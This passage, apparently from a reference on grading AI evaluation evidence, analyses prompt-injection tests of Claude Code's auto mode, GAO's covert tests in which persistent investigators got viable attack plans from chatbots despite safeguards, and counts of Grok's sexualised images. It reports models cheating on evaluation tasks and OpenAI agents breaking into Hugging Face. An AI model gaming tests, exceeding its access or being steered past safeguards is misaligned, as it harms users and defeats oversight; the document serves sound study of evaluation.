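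A single success reveals little about the success rate. If a tester makes one attempt and it works, the true rate could still be as low as 5%, since a rate of 5% would produce that result one time in 20. If the tester kept trying until something worked and nobody counted the attempts, the result doesn't establish even that lower limit.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask the user to approve its actions one at a time. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual subscribers and small teams. In this mode, a classifier (software that sorts items into categories) checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

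One danger for such agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a commissioned evaluation of this danger by the company Trajectory Labs. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

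With auto mode on, Anthropic's three models (Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) each resisted all 720 attempts. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, in the comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex agent, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) worked.

Zero successes doesn't mean a rate of zero. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

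**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

This is the rule of three, which also limits what Amazon's zero false matches could prove about Rekognition. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 720 attempts, the upper limit is 3/720, or about 0.4%.

However, the ten runs of each scenario are not independent. If a hidden instruction fails on the first run, it will probably fail on the next nine. In the extreme case, all ten runs of a scenario always end the same way and contain no more information than one run, so n is 72 and the upper limit is about 4%.

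The truth probably lies between these extremes. Statisticians describe how alike the runs are with a correlation, ρ. Together, the runs are as informative as 720 / (1 + 9ρ) independent attempts.

| Correlation between runs of one scenario | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 257 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

If a company's agents met 10,000 such attacks in a year, the limits in the top and bottom rows would allow up to about 42 and 420 successes, respectively. Results that are all zeros can't show which row applies, but the spread of Sol's 42 successes across scenarios could help. If they came from five scenarios that worked nearly every time, the correlation is high and the number of independent tests is closer to 72. If they came from 42 scenarios that each worked once, it is closer to 720.

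### How much of the result came from auto mode

The test provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because the models seem to have resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. Anthropic reports that its latest models had an average attack success rate of 0.09% when the testers switched the permission checks off. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode would then have reduced the number from two to zero, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

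Sol's results are more informative about a safeguard, because more attacks got far enough for the safeguard to matter. With full access and no review, 137 of 720 attacks (19.03%) succeeded. OpenAI's review mode cut that rate by more than two-thirds.

The same article also reports more direct tests of Anthropic's classifier. In one, 1,053 paid testers each saw a clearly dangerous command among their normal permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and let 116 through. In another, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

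One article gives failure rates of 0%, 7% and 11% for the same product. These are compatible because they measure different things. The two higher figures are the share of dangerous actions that the classifier misses. The 0% comes from the prompt-injection test, in which an attack had to fool the model and then get past the classifier. If an attack fooled the model once in 100 attempts and the classifier missed one dangerous action in ten, one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. This assumes that the two failures are unrelated. The real rate may be higher, because an attack that makes a harmful action look routine could cause both.

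### Attacks outside the set

The limits of 0.4% and 4% both depend on treating the 72 test scenarios as a random sample from a larger population of attacks. Nobody can sample attacks that have not been invented yet, so neither limit applies to attacks that differ from those in the test.

Trajectory Labs had also optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, rather than any of the models it tested. A real attacker can subscribe to the current product and keep changing an attack until it works. But in one respect the test may have been harder on the models than real use would be, because the testers connected them to a simple browser tool without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions.

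The day after Anthropic published the results, Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe them but wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later that month an independent researcher succeeded in 10 of 15 trials tailored to Opus 5 in auto mode.

That result proves that attacks on auto mode can work, and it doesn't contradict the zero in the commissioned test. It doesn't show that two-thirds of attacks succeed, because the samples were small, by the researcher's own description, and the trials covered only a few versions of a purpose-built attack. The 10 successes matter more to a user deciding whether to let an agent handle bank details. For a buyer comparing how two products cope with a fixed set of known attacks, the 720 attempts are more useful.

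Records of real use avoid unrepresentative attacks, but the rates they give may be calculated from only some sessions. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

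These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. If Anthropic's systems flagged 1% of auto mode sessions and missed nothing, 2.4% would mean about one harmful session in 4,000. The comparison between the two modes also depends on how often each was flagged. If auto mode sessions were three times as likely to be flagged, they would contain serious harm slightly more often overall than sessions in the other mode.

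### GAO's covert tests of chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates and audits for the US Congress. Although part of the government, it doesn't regulate AI companies, so its tests count as an independent evaluation. Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, reports covert tests of four of the most used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

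GAO ran the tests in the spring. It randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bomb attack and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid, and tested each chatbot once (ABC News, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, 2026). Investigators were to end a test when the chatbot produced information that might be feasible, or after 24 working hours without any (Brinsa, *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, 2026). All four tests ended in under 12 hours with information that GAO judged viable.

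"Viable" meant that a person could probably carry out a plan made with the information, not that the attack would succeed. GAO checked the material through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. The investigators did not build or attack anything and could not verify every step. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that they also found mistakes, including roads in the wrong places.

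The four results show that each chatbot, in the version available that spring, could give a persistent tester this kind of help, but not how often it would. If every such project had a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed about 6% of the time.

Readers can't use the tests to rank the companies either. GAO labelled the chatbots A to D without revealing which was which, and tested each on only one of the two scenarios. A company might have had a different result if GAO had tested its chatbot on the other scenario.

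It is also unclear how much the chatbots helped. GAO says that the information wasn't new but that the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. All four tests used AI, so they can't show how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine. A randomised comparison like METR's study of research speed could measure the difference.

The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful material out of an AI system and said it took the finding seriously. Mascaro reports, however, that Anthropic could not verify GAO's results.

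Anthropic's difficulty arose partly because GAO withheld details of the models and results from its public report to prevent misuse, though it shared findings with companies that asked. There is a good reason for this secrecy, as there is for CAISI's private benchmarks, but it makes outside checking harder. Repeating the tests on current models would show whether the improvements worked without requiring anyone to publish the dangerous details.

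### Whether the safeguards "failed"

The summary of *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) says the chatbots' guardrails "failed to prevent" the plans. Brinsa stresses that the safeguards did activate. Both descriptions match GAO's findings. In every test, the chatbot or its operator refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators still got what they wanted.

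The disagreement is about what a safeguard is supposed to achieve. The safeguard often recognised and refused dangerous requests, but four times out of four it failed to stop a determined person from finishing with a usable plan. A company that measures only refusals could report a good score for a conversation in which the user still got such a plan.

OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from GAO's testing and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. GAO, however, counted whole projects, and a low failure rate per response is compatible with a high rate per project. For example, if each response had an independent 1% chance of falling short, 325 responses would include at least one failure 96% of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because real responses in a conversation aren't independent and several acceptable answers can add up to something dangerous.

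Fixed tests may miss this. According to Brinsa, GAO's prepared prompts, drawn from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, failed on all four chatbots. If the investigators had stopped there, they would have reported no successes. The same happened with auto mode, where a fixed set of attacks failed but a researcher who focused on that product later got through.

The events after the tests are also hard to classify. One company suspended the covert account after testing ended, and two deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. A suspension might stop a real attacker from asking for more help, but the attacker would still have any plan they had already copied.

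To estimate a rate, GAO would need more testers and a fixed time limit. Suppose 20 people each spent up to 24 working hours on one chatbot and 12 of them obtained a viable plan. The estimated success rate would be 60%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. If only four of 20 succeeded after an update, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. Such a study would be expensive, and evaluators would have to protect 20 sets of dangerous results instead of one.

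Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, announced hearings in response to the report. She called the threat "no longer theoretical" and said a major AI-assisted attack was inevitable unless Congress acted. GAO's tests support the first statement, and so do the cases ABC News mentions, in which authorities say gunmen used AI to plan shootings in Florida and Canada. Her prediction needs other evidence, such as how many people want to carry out attacks and how often a lack of information stops them.

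### Estimating how many sexualised images Grok made

On 29 December 2025, users of the social network X got a feature that let them ask Grok to alter photos of real people, including by removing their clothes. Because the results appeared publicly on X, nobody needed a test to show that this failure could happen, but the number of images was still unknown.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. From this, CCDH estimated that the full set contained 3,002,712 sexualised images. It also identified 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in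 the full set.

The larger estimate is given to seven digits, which is more precise than the method allows. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 2.97 million to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is much less certain in relative terms because it comes from only 101 cases, and its interval is about 19,000 to 28,000.

Those intervals don't account for classification errors. CCDH's table attributes its results to "AI-assisted analysis", while a spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. Both could be true if people checked the software's decisions, but how thoroughly they checked matters most for the rare category.

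Suppose the software wrongly labelled one in every 1,000 other images as a sexualised image of a child. About 20 of the 101 cases found in the sample would then be false, and they would add about 4,600 to the estimated total. Removing those errors by reviewing the 101 images by hand would take little work. Finding cases that the software had missed would take much more, because they would be scattered among the other 19,899 images. Even a careful reviewer, though, can't always tell a 17-year-old from an adult by appearance.

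The larger estimate is harder to overturn, because about two million images would remain even if a third of those CCDH called sexualised were mislabelled. But it is a count of images, not victims. One person may appear in many images, and an image alone often doesn't show whether the person in it is real or consented to it.

### Comparing the other counts

The New York Times (2026) separately estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. It used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January, and another to identify which of those were sexual. Journalists then checked a selection by hand.

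| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of women | 29 December to 8 January | Almost 2 million |
| The New York Times | Sexualised images of women | Nine days | At least 1.8 million |
| Peryton Intelligence | Individual requests | 2 January only | 199,612 |

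Most of the gap between CCDH's estimate of 3 million and the Times estimate of 1.8 million disappears when both are limited to images of women. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH's total included almost two million images showing women, or about 180,000 a day. The Times estimate works out to about 200,000 a day. The two groups used different samples, so their similar results make a large error by either one less likely. They could still share a bias, since both relied partly on AI to decide what counted as sexual.

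Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* reports a figure from Peryton Intelligence, a company that studies online hate, for the busiest day of the trend. That figure is lower than the daily average from CCDH's estimate, which is about 273,000 sexualised images. An average can't be higher than the peak of the same quantity, so Peryton must have counted something narrower or missed some requests. One request might also have produced more than one image.

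### What the estimates could change

Grok's developer, then called xAI, and X are both Elon Musk's companies. They limited the feature before CCDH published its estimate on 22 January. Only paying users could use it from 9 January, and on 14 January X added technical restrictions on undressing people in photos. Gilmour (2026), in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*, reported on 22 January that the UK government was already pressing X to comply with British law.

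So CCDH's estimate can't explain the restrictions or the earlier government pressure. The images were public, and people objected to them before anyone had published a total. For some kinds of harm, it is right to act before measuring how common they are. A platform should remove a sexualised image of a child whether it is the only one or one of 23,000, and waiting for a reliable rate would leave it online.

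The estimates helped in judging the scale of the failure. An estimated 65% of the images the feature produced were sexualised. If the rate had been one in 10,000, X could reasonably have described the problem as a few users abusing the feature. By 4 February, the Times article was in the record of a US House hearing, and legislators could use its figures to question how the feature had been released.

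Sampling can also show whether a company has removed harmful content. CCDH found that 29% of the 101 sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January, the day after the technical restrictions. If the sample was representative, roughly 6,700 such images were still public, though because the sample was small, the true number could plausibly have been from about 4,500 to 9,600.

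Restrictions on new images need a separate check. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the standalone Grok app could still undress people in photos after X had restricted the feature. Those existence claims were enough to show that the restrictions on X had not solved the whole problem. A second random sample from X, taken after 14 January and classified in the same way, could measure how much the restrictions had reduced the rate of sexualized images there. The app would be harder to sample because its images aren't automatically public.

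## Which AI results can be corrected, and how to grade independent evidence

The EPA could correct PurpleAir readings because the five conditions across the top of this table held at least approximately. No AI case meets all five as clearly.

| Case | Same target quantity | Accepted reference | Paired results | Stable error | No reaction to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PurpleAir sensors | Yes | Yes, filters | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
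| Gender classification (academics and Amazon) | No, versions and thresholds differed | Partly, labels came from names and appearance | No | No, updates changed it | Yes, though companies could tune to similar photos |
| Arena ratings | No, votes are not quality | No | No | No | No, developers tune models to voters |
| DeepSeek V4's lag | No, each source chose its own tests | Only for single tasks | Only on GPQA Diamond | Unknown | Unknown |
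| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | No, there are three ways to count cheating | Partly, 5 of 31 long tasks have measured human times | No | No | No, Sol exploited the tests |
| Attacks on safeguards | No | None for future attacks | No | No | No, attackers adapt |
| Sexualised images from Grok | Yes, once limited to women | Yes, careful human review | Some, from hand checks | Probably, over a few days | Yes |

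The count of Grok images comes closest, because the images are fixed records that people can look at again. CCDH classified 65% of its random sample as sexualised with the help of AI. Suppose reviewers check several hundred of those images by hand. They find that the software catches 95% of the images they call sexualised, but also wrongly labels 20% of the others. If s is the true share, then:

0.65 = 0.95 × s + 0.20 × (1 − s), which gives s = (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60

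The estimated total would fall from 3.0 million to about 2.8 million. Epidemiologists correct disease counts for an imperfect test in the same way. The formula would not apply to another image generator, because the software might misclassify its pictures more or less often.

### What a correction could remove

Differences in scoring are the easiest to correct, often without statistics. ARC Prize's run of o3 at its high setting scores 82%, or about 30% if missing answers count as wrong. Anyone with the record of each answer can calculate both scores. IBM and the Gender Shades researchers could have settled much of their disagreement by publishing each photo's result with its confidence score. Recalculating shows how much the scoring rule changes the result, but someone still has to decide which rule suits the use.

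A difference in scaffold needs a correction model, fitted to models that evaluators have run with both scaffolds. Adding a fixed number of percentage points could push a high score above 100%, so it is better to add a constant to the log-odds:

log-odds with scaffold B = log-odds with scaffold A + c

Suppose c averages 0.5 across the models with paired runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A new model that scores 60% with scaffold A would then score about 71% with scaffold B, with a two-standard-deviation range of 62% to 79%. This estimate is precise enough to explain why two evaluators disagree by ten points, but too imprecise to rank two similar models.

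The correction above can greatly underestimate the effect of a real scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one, a shift of 6.4 in log-odds. The correction would have predicted 74% with the more powerful harness.

Similarly, if a developer publishes scores at three computing budgets, others can estimate the score at a budget in between. Estimating a score above the largest budget repeats the problem of 2020, when smoke was thicker than any in the data behind EPA's linear correction.

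Leaked test questions push scores upwards, but writing new questions is simpler than correcting the scores. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite one study as strong evidence of leaks in about half of 31 models, although MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see* points out that the study's abstract gives no such fraction and covers only mathematical reasoning. *Double Blind Evals* also cites a finding that leaks inflate scores more in larger models and when more of the test has leaked. A correction would therefore require knowing how much of the test each model had seen, which usually only the developer could find out.

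### What needs a new test, and what needs a label

Some questions need new measurements because nobody collected the information and no formula can supply it. These include whether Sol could have honestly done the tasks on which it always cheated, how much Amazon's update changed Rekognition's results, and how often GAO's four chatbots would produce a viable plan.

Other disagreements disappear once each figure is labeled with what it measures. V4 Pro can be both five months behind on short hacking tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's mix of five domains. Gender classification errors and false matches in face recognition are both real, but they are errors on different tasks, so one rate isn't a biased estimate of the other. Researchers could test many products on both tasks to see whether the gender classification error rate predicts the false match rate. If it does, they could use it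 to forecast false match rates for products nobody has tested on recognition and decide which to test next, but the forecast wouldn't replace measuring those rates.

### Substitutes for a reference measurement

Some AI results can be corrected towards a known answer, which serves the same purpose as the weighed filter. NIST knew which photos showed the same person, and an engineer can often establish whether a program works. Broad quantities such as "general capability" or "risk of misuse" have no equivalent reference, so there is nothing to correct those results towards.

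The air filter method is also partly a convention, because it measures whatever a filter collects under prescribed conditions. A regulator could likewise make AI results comparable by prescribing a reference procedure with fixed tasks, a fixed scaffold and budget, and scoring checked by hand. But filter readings also matter because health studies have linked given readings to given amounts of harm, and AI scores mostly lack that link. There are three partial substitutes, of which only incident data directly show how scores relate to harm.

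Two organisations can test the same version of a model with the same settings. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that repeating a test often exposes mistakes in the original run, biased scoring, or sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. Agreement between the two runs makes these problems less likely, but it can't expose faults in the questions, such as the errors in the old version of FrontierMath.

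**Held-out tests.** New questions show whether a model can do more than repeat answers it has seen, but they may not resemble real use. They can also lose their value quickly, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer.

**Incident data.** If one model scores worse than another on a safety test and later causes more harm per use, the test probably measured something important. Checking this requires good records. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents and found that such records are scattered and inconsistent. A flaw is a condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not it has hurt anyone. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation.

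The 12 forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Most forms had a field for the model's name but not for its exact version or how the person had reached it, such as through a website or inside another company's product. Without those details, it is hard to match an incident to a test. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and then built a common form with six required fields. Users first select the type of problem and then see only the questions that apply, and one report can be sent to several developers and databases.

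Comparing incident rates requires knowing how often each model is used, which better reporting forms won't provide. Suppose model A has 30 reported incidents and model B has 10. If people held 300 million sessions with A and 20 million with B, then B's reported incident rate is five times A's. Users of one product may also be more willing to report problems. For rare disasters, such as an attack with a biological weapon, waiting for enough incidents to validate a test would defeat the test's purpose.

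### Levels of assurance for audits

When nobody can correct a result, a regulator can still judge how much to trust it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be about a company's safety and security practices.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor cannot rule out |
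|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Some view of how key systems work inside, safety documents and decision records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
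| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant staff | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus surprise inspections and tamper-evident records of computing | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The level describes the auditor's confidence, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

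Higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. A developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier internal model that the auditor never sees. The public product can also change after the audit, for instance when the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter.

METR's assessment of Sol resembles AAL-1. METR saw the model's raw reasoning, but it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and had no way to detect deliberate concealment. Its report could be excellent by AAL-1 standards and still contain no reliable time horizon.

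### AEF-1 and the evaluators it leaves out

Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a collaborative network of leading independent evaluators. In 2025 the forum released AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator needs at least the freedom to ask a model its own questions, and ideally access to the model's internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

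Adan and colleagues compared AEF-1 with African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Of the eight that ran an evaluation with an African evaluator, none documented all the conditions. The conditions may still have been met, since published papers rarely describe them. The researchers also note that few academic evaluations anywhere would pass. The two that came closest were a speech-recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda and a South African study of how software reads sentiment in local languages. Lack of money, rather than a provider's terms, limited both studies.

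The paper separates authority over a test's design from authority over the computers and model access the test depends on. In a joint exercise by government institutes in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. The institutes leading the exercise ran those tasks with their own scoring tools. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring.

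AALs and AEF-1 are useful for judging audits and the conditions under which evaluators work, but less useful for judging whether a particular number is right. METR had good access to Sol but could not produce a reliable score, while Buolamwini and Gebru reached a sound finding without special access to Microsoft's, IBM's or Megvii's software. A regulator considering a single disputed result therefore needs to grade the result as well.

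### Payment, contracts and competitors

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It does accept free credits for using models from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The credits are worth less than a contract, but the companies can still stop providing them.

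From 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission outside audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. If companies choose their auditors, they may favour lenient ones. Brundage has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sensibly treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems, because a levy on developers does little for independence if their representatives decide who gets the grants.

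Contracts can limit what an evaluation covers before it begins. In August 2026, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The scope it had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. Even if METR was free to publish everything it found, it might have no findings about the cause. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that excessive control over an evaluator's access, notes or records can also undermine independence. It suggests rotating evaluators, because people who work with the same company for years may become too comfortable with it.

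Evaluators can also have a reason to make a developer look bad. Most of the researchers who criticised Arena worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Anthropic paid for a test in which its own models beat OpenAI's. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to lead. Rejecting all such evidence would be a mistake, since competitors often have the most knowledge and the strongest motive to look for errors. Cohere's researchers published enough detail for LMArena to challenge their figures, and evaluators with a stake in the result should be required to do the same.

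### Secret weights and secret questions

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. A thief who copies a model's weights can use the model without any safeguards. Evaluators sometimes need a version with fewer safeguards to find out what the model can do, and that version would be dangerous if it leaked. A detailed description of a safeguard can help people get around it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore argues for giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and only after they have shown they can protect it. It adds that full replication takes a lot of staff time and computing power, and may be impossible when the method depends on trade secrets.

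This case is strong for weights and for models without safeguards, but much weaker for the name of a scaffold, the token limit or the number of attempts, which reveal little to a thief or a competitor. Who decides what is necessary also matters, because an evaluator who finds something unexpected may need a document that nobody thought of at the start. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for disputes over access, and say that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

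Evaluators also keep their questions secret. In August 2026, Google and several partners announced a test designed to protect both sides' secrets. AVERI evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with unused questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts."

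The method uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. The chips also sign a digital fingerprint of the software that is running. Trask and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows:

1. Google and the evaluator approve the code that will run.
2. Each side checks the fingerprint to make sure that the enclave is running that code.
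3. Google sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. The model answers inside the enclave, the evaluator gets the results, and the enclave shuts down.

Both sides also had code they wanted to hide, so the design lets them redact parts of it, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. An evaluator can then accept code it cannot read, because that code cannot send the questions to Google.

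The pilot fell short of this design. MINT Research reports that moving the whole model onto open-source components was too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody could inspect or check against the list. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to verify it, and Google's own services signed and checked the fingerprint. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. Here the cloud company also owned the model, which gave it an interest in the questions.

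OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could not see the model's responses either. AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. Because the weights are hidden, the evaluator also needs another way to confirm that customers get the same model. Still, the enclave added less than 5% computing overhead, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, which should take less work with practice.

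### Four tiers for single results

The scheme below is this reference's own synthesis, and no regulator has adopted it. Like the EU's tiers for air measurements, it grades evidence by how it was produced. It applies to one result at a time, regardless of who made the measurement.

| Tier | Entry conditions | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | It names the system and date, says what happened and includes some evidence | Choosing what to test, and asking the developer for an explanation |
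| 2. Documented result | It states the target quantity, exact version, scaffold, budget, scoring rule, all attempts and variants tried, who paid and who could edit the text. An outside reviewer can inspect anything secret | Estimating a rate and its error, comparing systems tested in the same way, and justifying a confirmatory test |
| 3. Reproduced result | A second organisation, outside the first one's control, measures the same target quantity and agrees within the stated error | Public comparisons and warnings, and temporary decisions |
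| 4. Confirmed result | A stronger measurement, using a reference with known error, supports the result for the version and conditions that the decision concerns | Deciding whether a system meets a fixed limit |

A confirmed result must also meet the conditions for documentation, but it doesn't need a separate reproduction, since confirmation is a stronger test that already covers it. For an existence claim, reproduction means that someone else can produce the failure from the record. An estimate that combines several tests gets the tier of the weakest test that could change its conclusion.

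Existing guidance covers much of what a documented result needs. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to say which risks they are testing and whether the test represents typical users, experts or attackers. *PREP-Eval v1.0* sets out a protocol in which evaluators register their plan in advance and explain any departures from it, which makes it harder to run many tests and publish only the most striking one.

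The same rules apply to developers and governments. The *Evaluation Cards* survey found that 96.5% of published results lacked at least one basic setting, so nearly all of them would start as reports. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) found that an outside check can also improve a developer's reasoning. It reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals of its own, and raised substantial new concerns that affected how far the argument applied.

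| Claim | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: o3 solves over 25% of FrontierMath | Report | OpenAI did not publish the settings behind the score |
| Epoch AI: the released o3 solves about 10% | Documented | OpenAI's similar lower score came from a different version and set of questions |
| DeepSeek: V4 Pro's score on GPQA Diamond | Reproduced | CAISI got a matching score on its own servers |
| CAISI: V4 Pro is eight months behind | Report | No outsider can inspect PortBench, which produces much of the gap |
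| *Gender Shades*: error rates for products from 2017 | Documented | The follow-up tested newer versions |
| Amazon: no significant difference between ethnic groups | Report | Amazon gave no error rates by group |
| NIST: false matches are more common in some groups | Confirmed for the tested algorithms and photos, if an outside reviewer can check the identity labels | NIST knew who was in the photos and extended its earlier tests |
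| Arena: Llama 4 Maverick's rating of 1417 | Report, for the experimental version only | Meta did not publish its other variants' scores |
| METR: Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours | None | METR does not consider the figure robust |
| Sol sometimes cheats on tasks | Reproduced | METR and OpenAI both found cases |
| Anthropic: no successes in 720 attacks on auto mode | Documented for those attacks, if an outside reviewer can inspect them | Anthropic paid for the test, and a later researcher used different attacks |
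| GAO: chatbots produced viable attack plans | Documented for ChatGPT | OpenAI reviewed the responses, but Anthropic could not verify GAO's results |
| CCDH: Grok made almost two million sexualised images of women | Reproduced | The New York Times got a similar daily rate from a different sample |
| CCDH: about 23,000 images appeared to show children | Report | It is unclear how thoroughly people checked the 101 cases behind the estimate |

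Some of these placements look harsh. CAISI's work on V4 Pro was far more careful than a typical company announcement, yet its headline figure is in the same tier as OpenAI's 25%. CAISI could raise its figure's tier without publishing any questions, by letting a reviewer from another institute or a university examine PortBench's tasks and grading. OpenAI could have raised its own by listing its settings. A tier measures only the evidence for a claim, not how serious the harm is.

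Results also go out of date. A tier applies to the version and conditions in the record, so a new version needs new evidence unless somebody can show that the change doesn't matter. Outsiders can't reproduce a result after the developer withdraws the tested version, as they found with o3-preview. Regulators could ask developers to keep tested versions available to evaluators for a set period, perhaps a year.

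### Evaluators with little money

Strict tiers could exclude people who cannot afford the tests. Adan and colleagues point out that organisations with plenty of infrastructure wrote most of the minimum standards, including AEF-1. Few community groups could pay for an AAL-1 audit. If regulators considered only confirmed results, they would hear mostly from governments and rich institutes.

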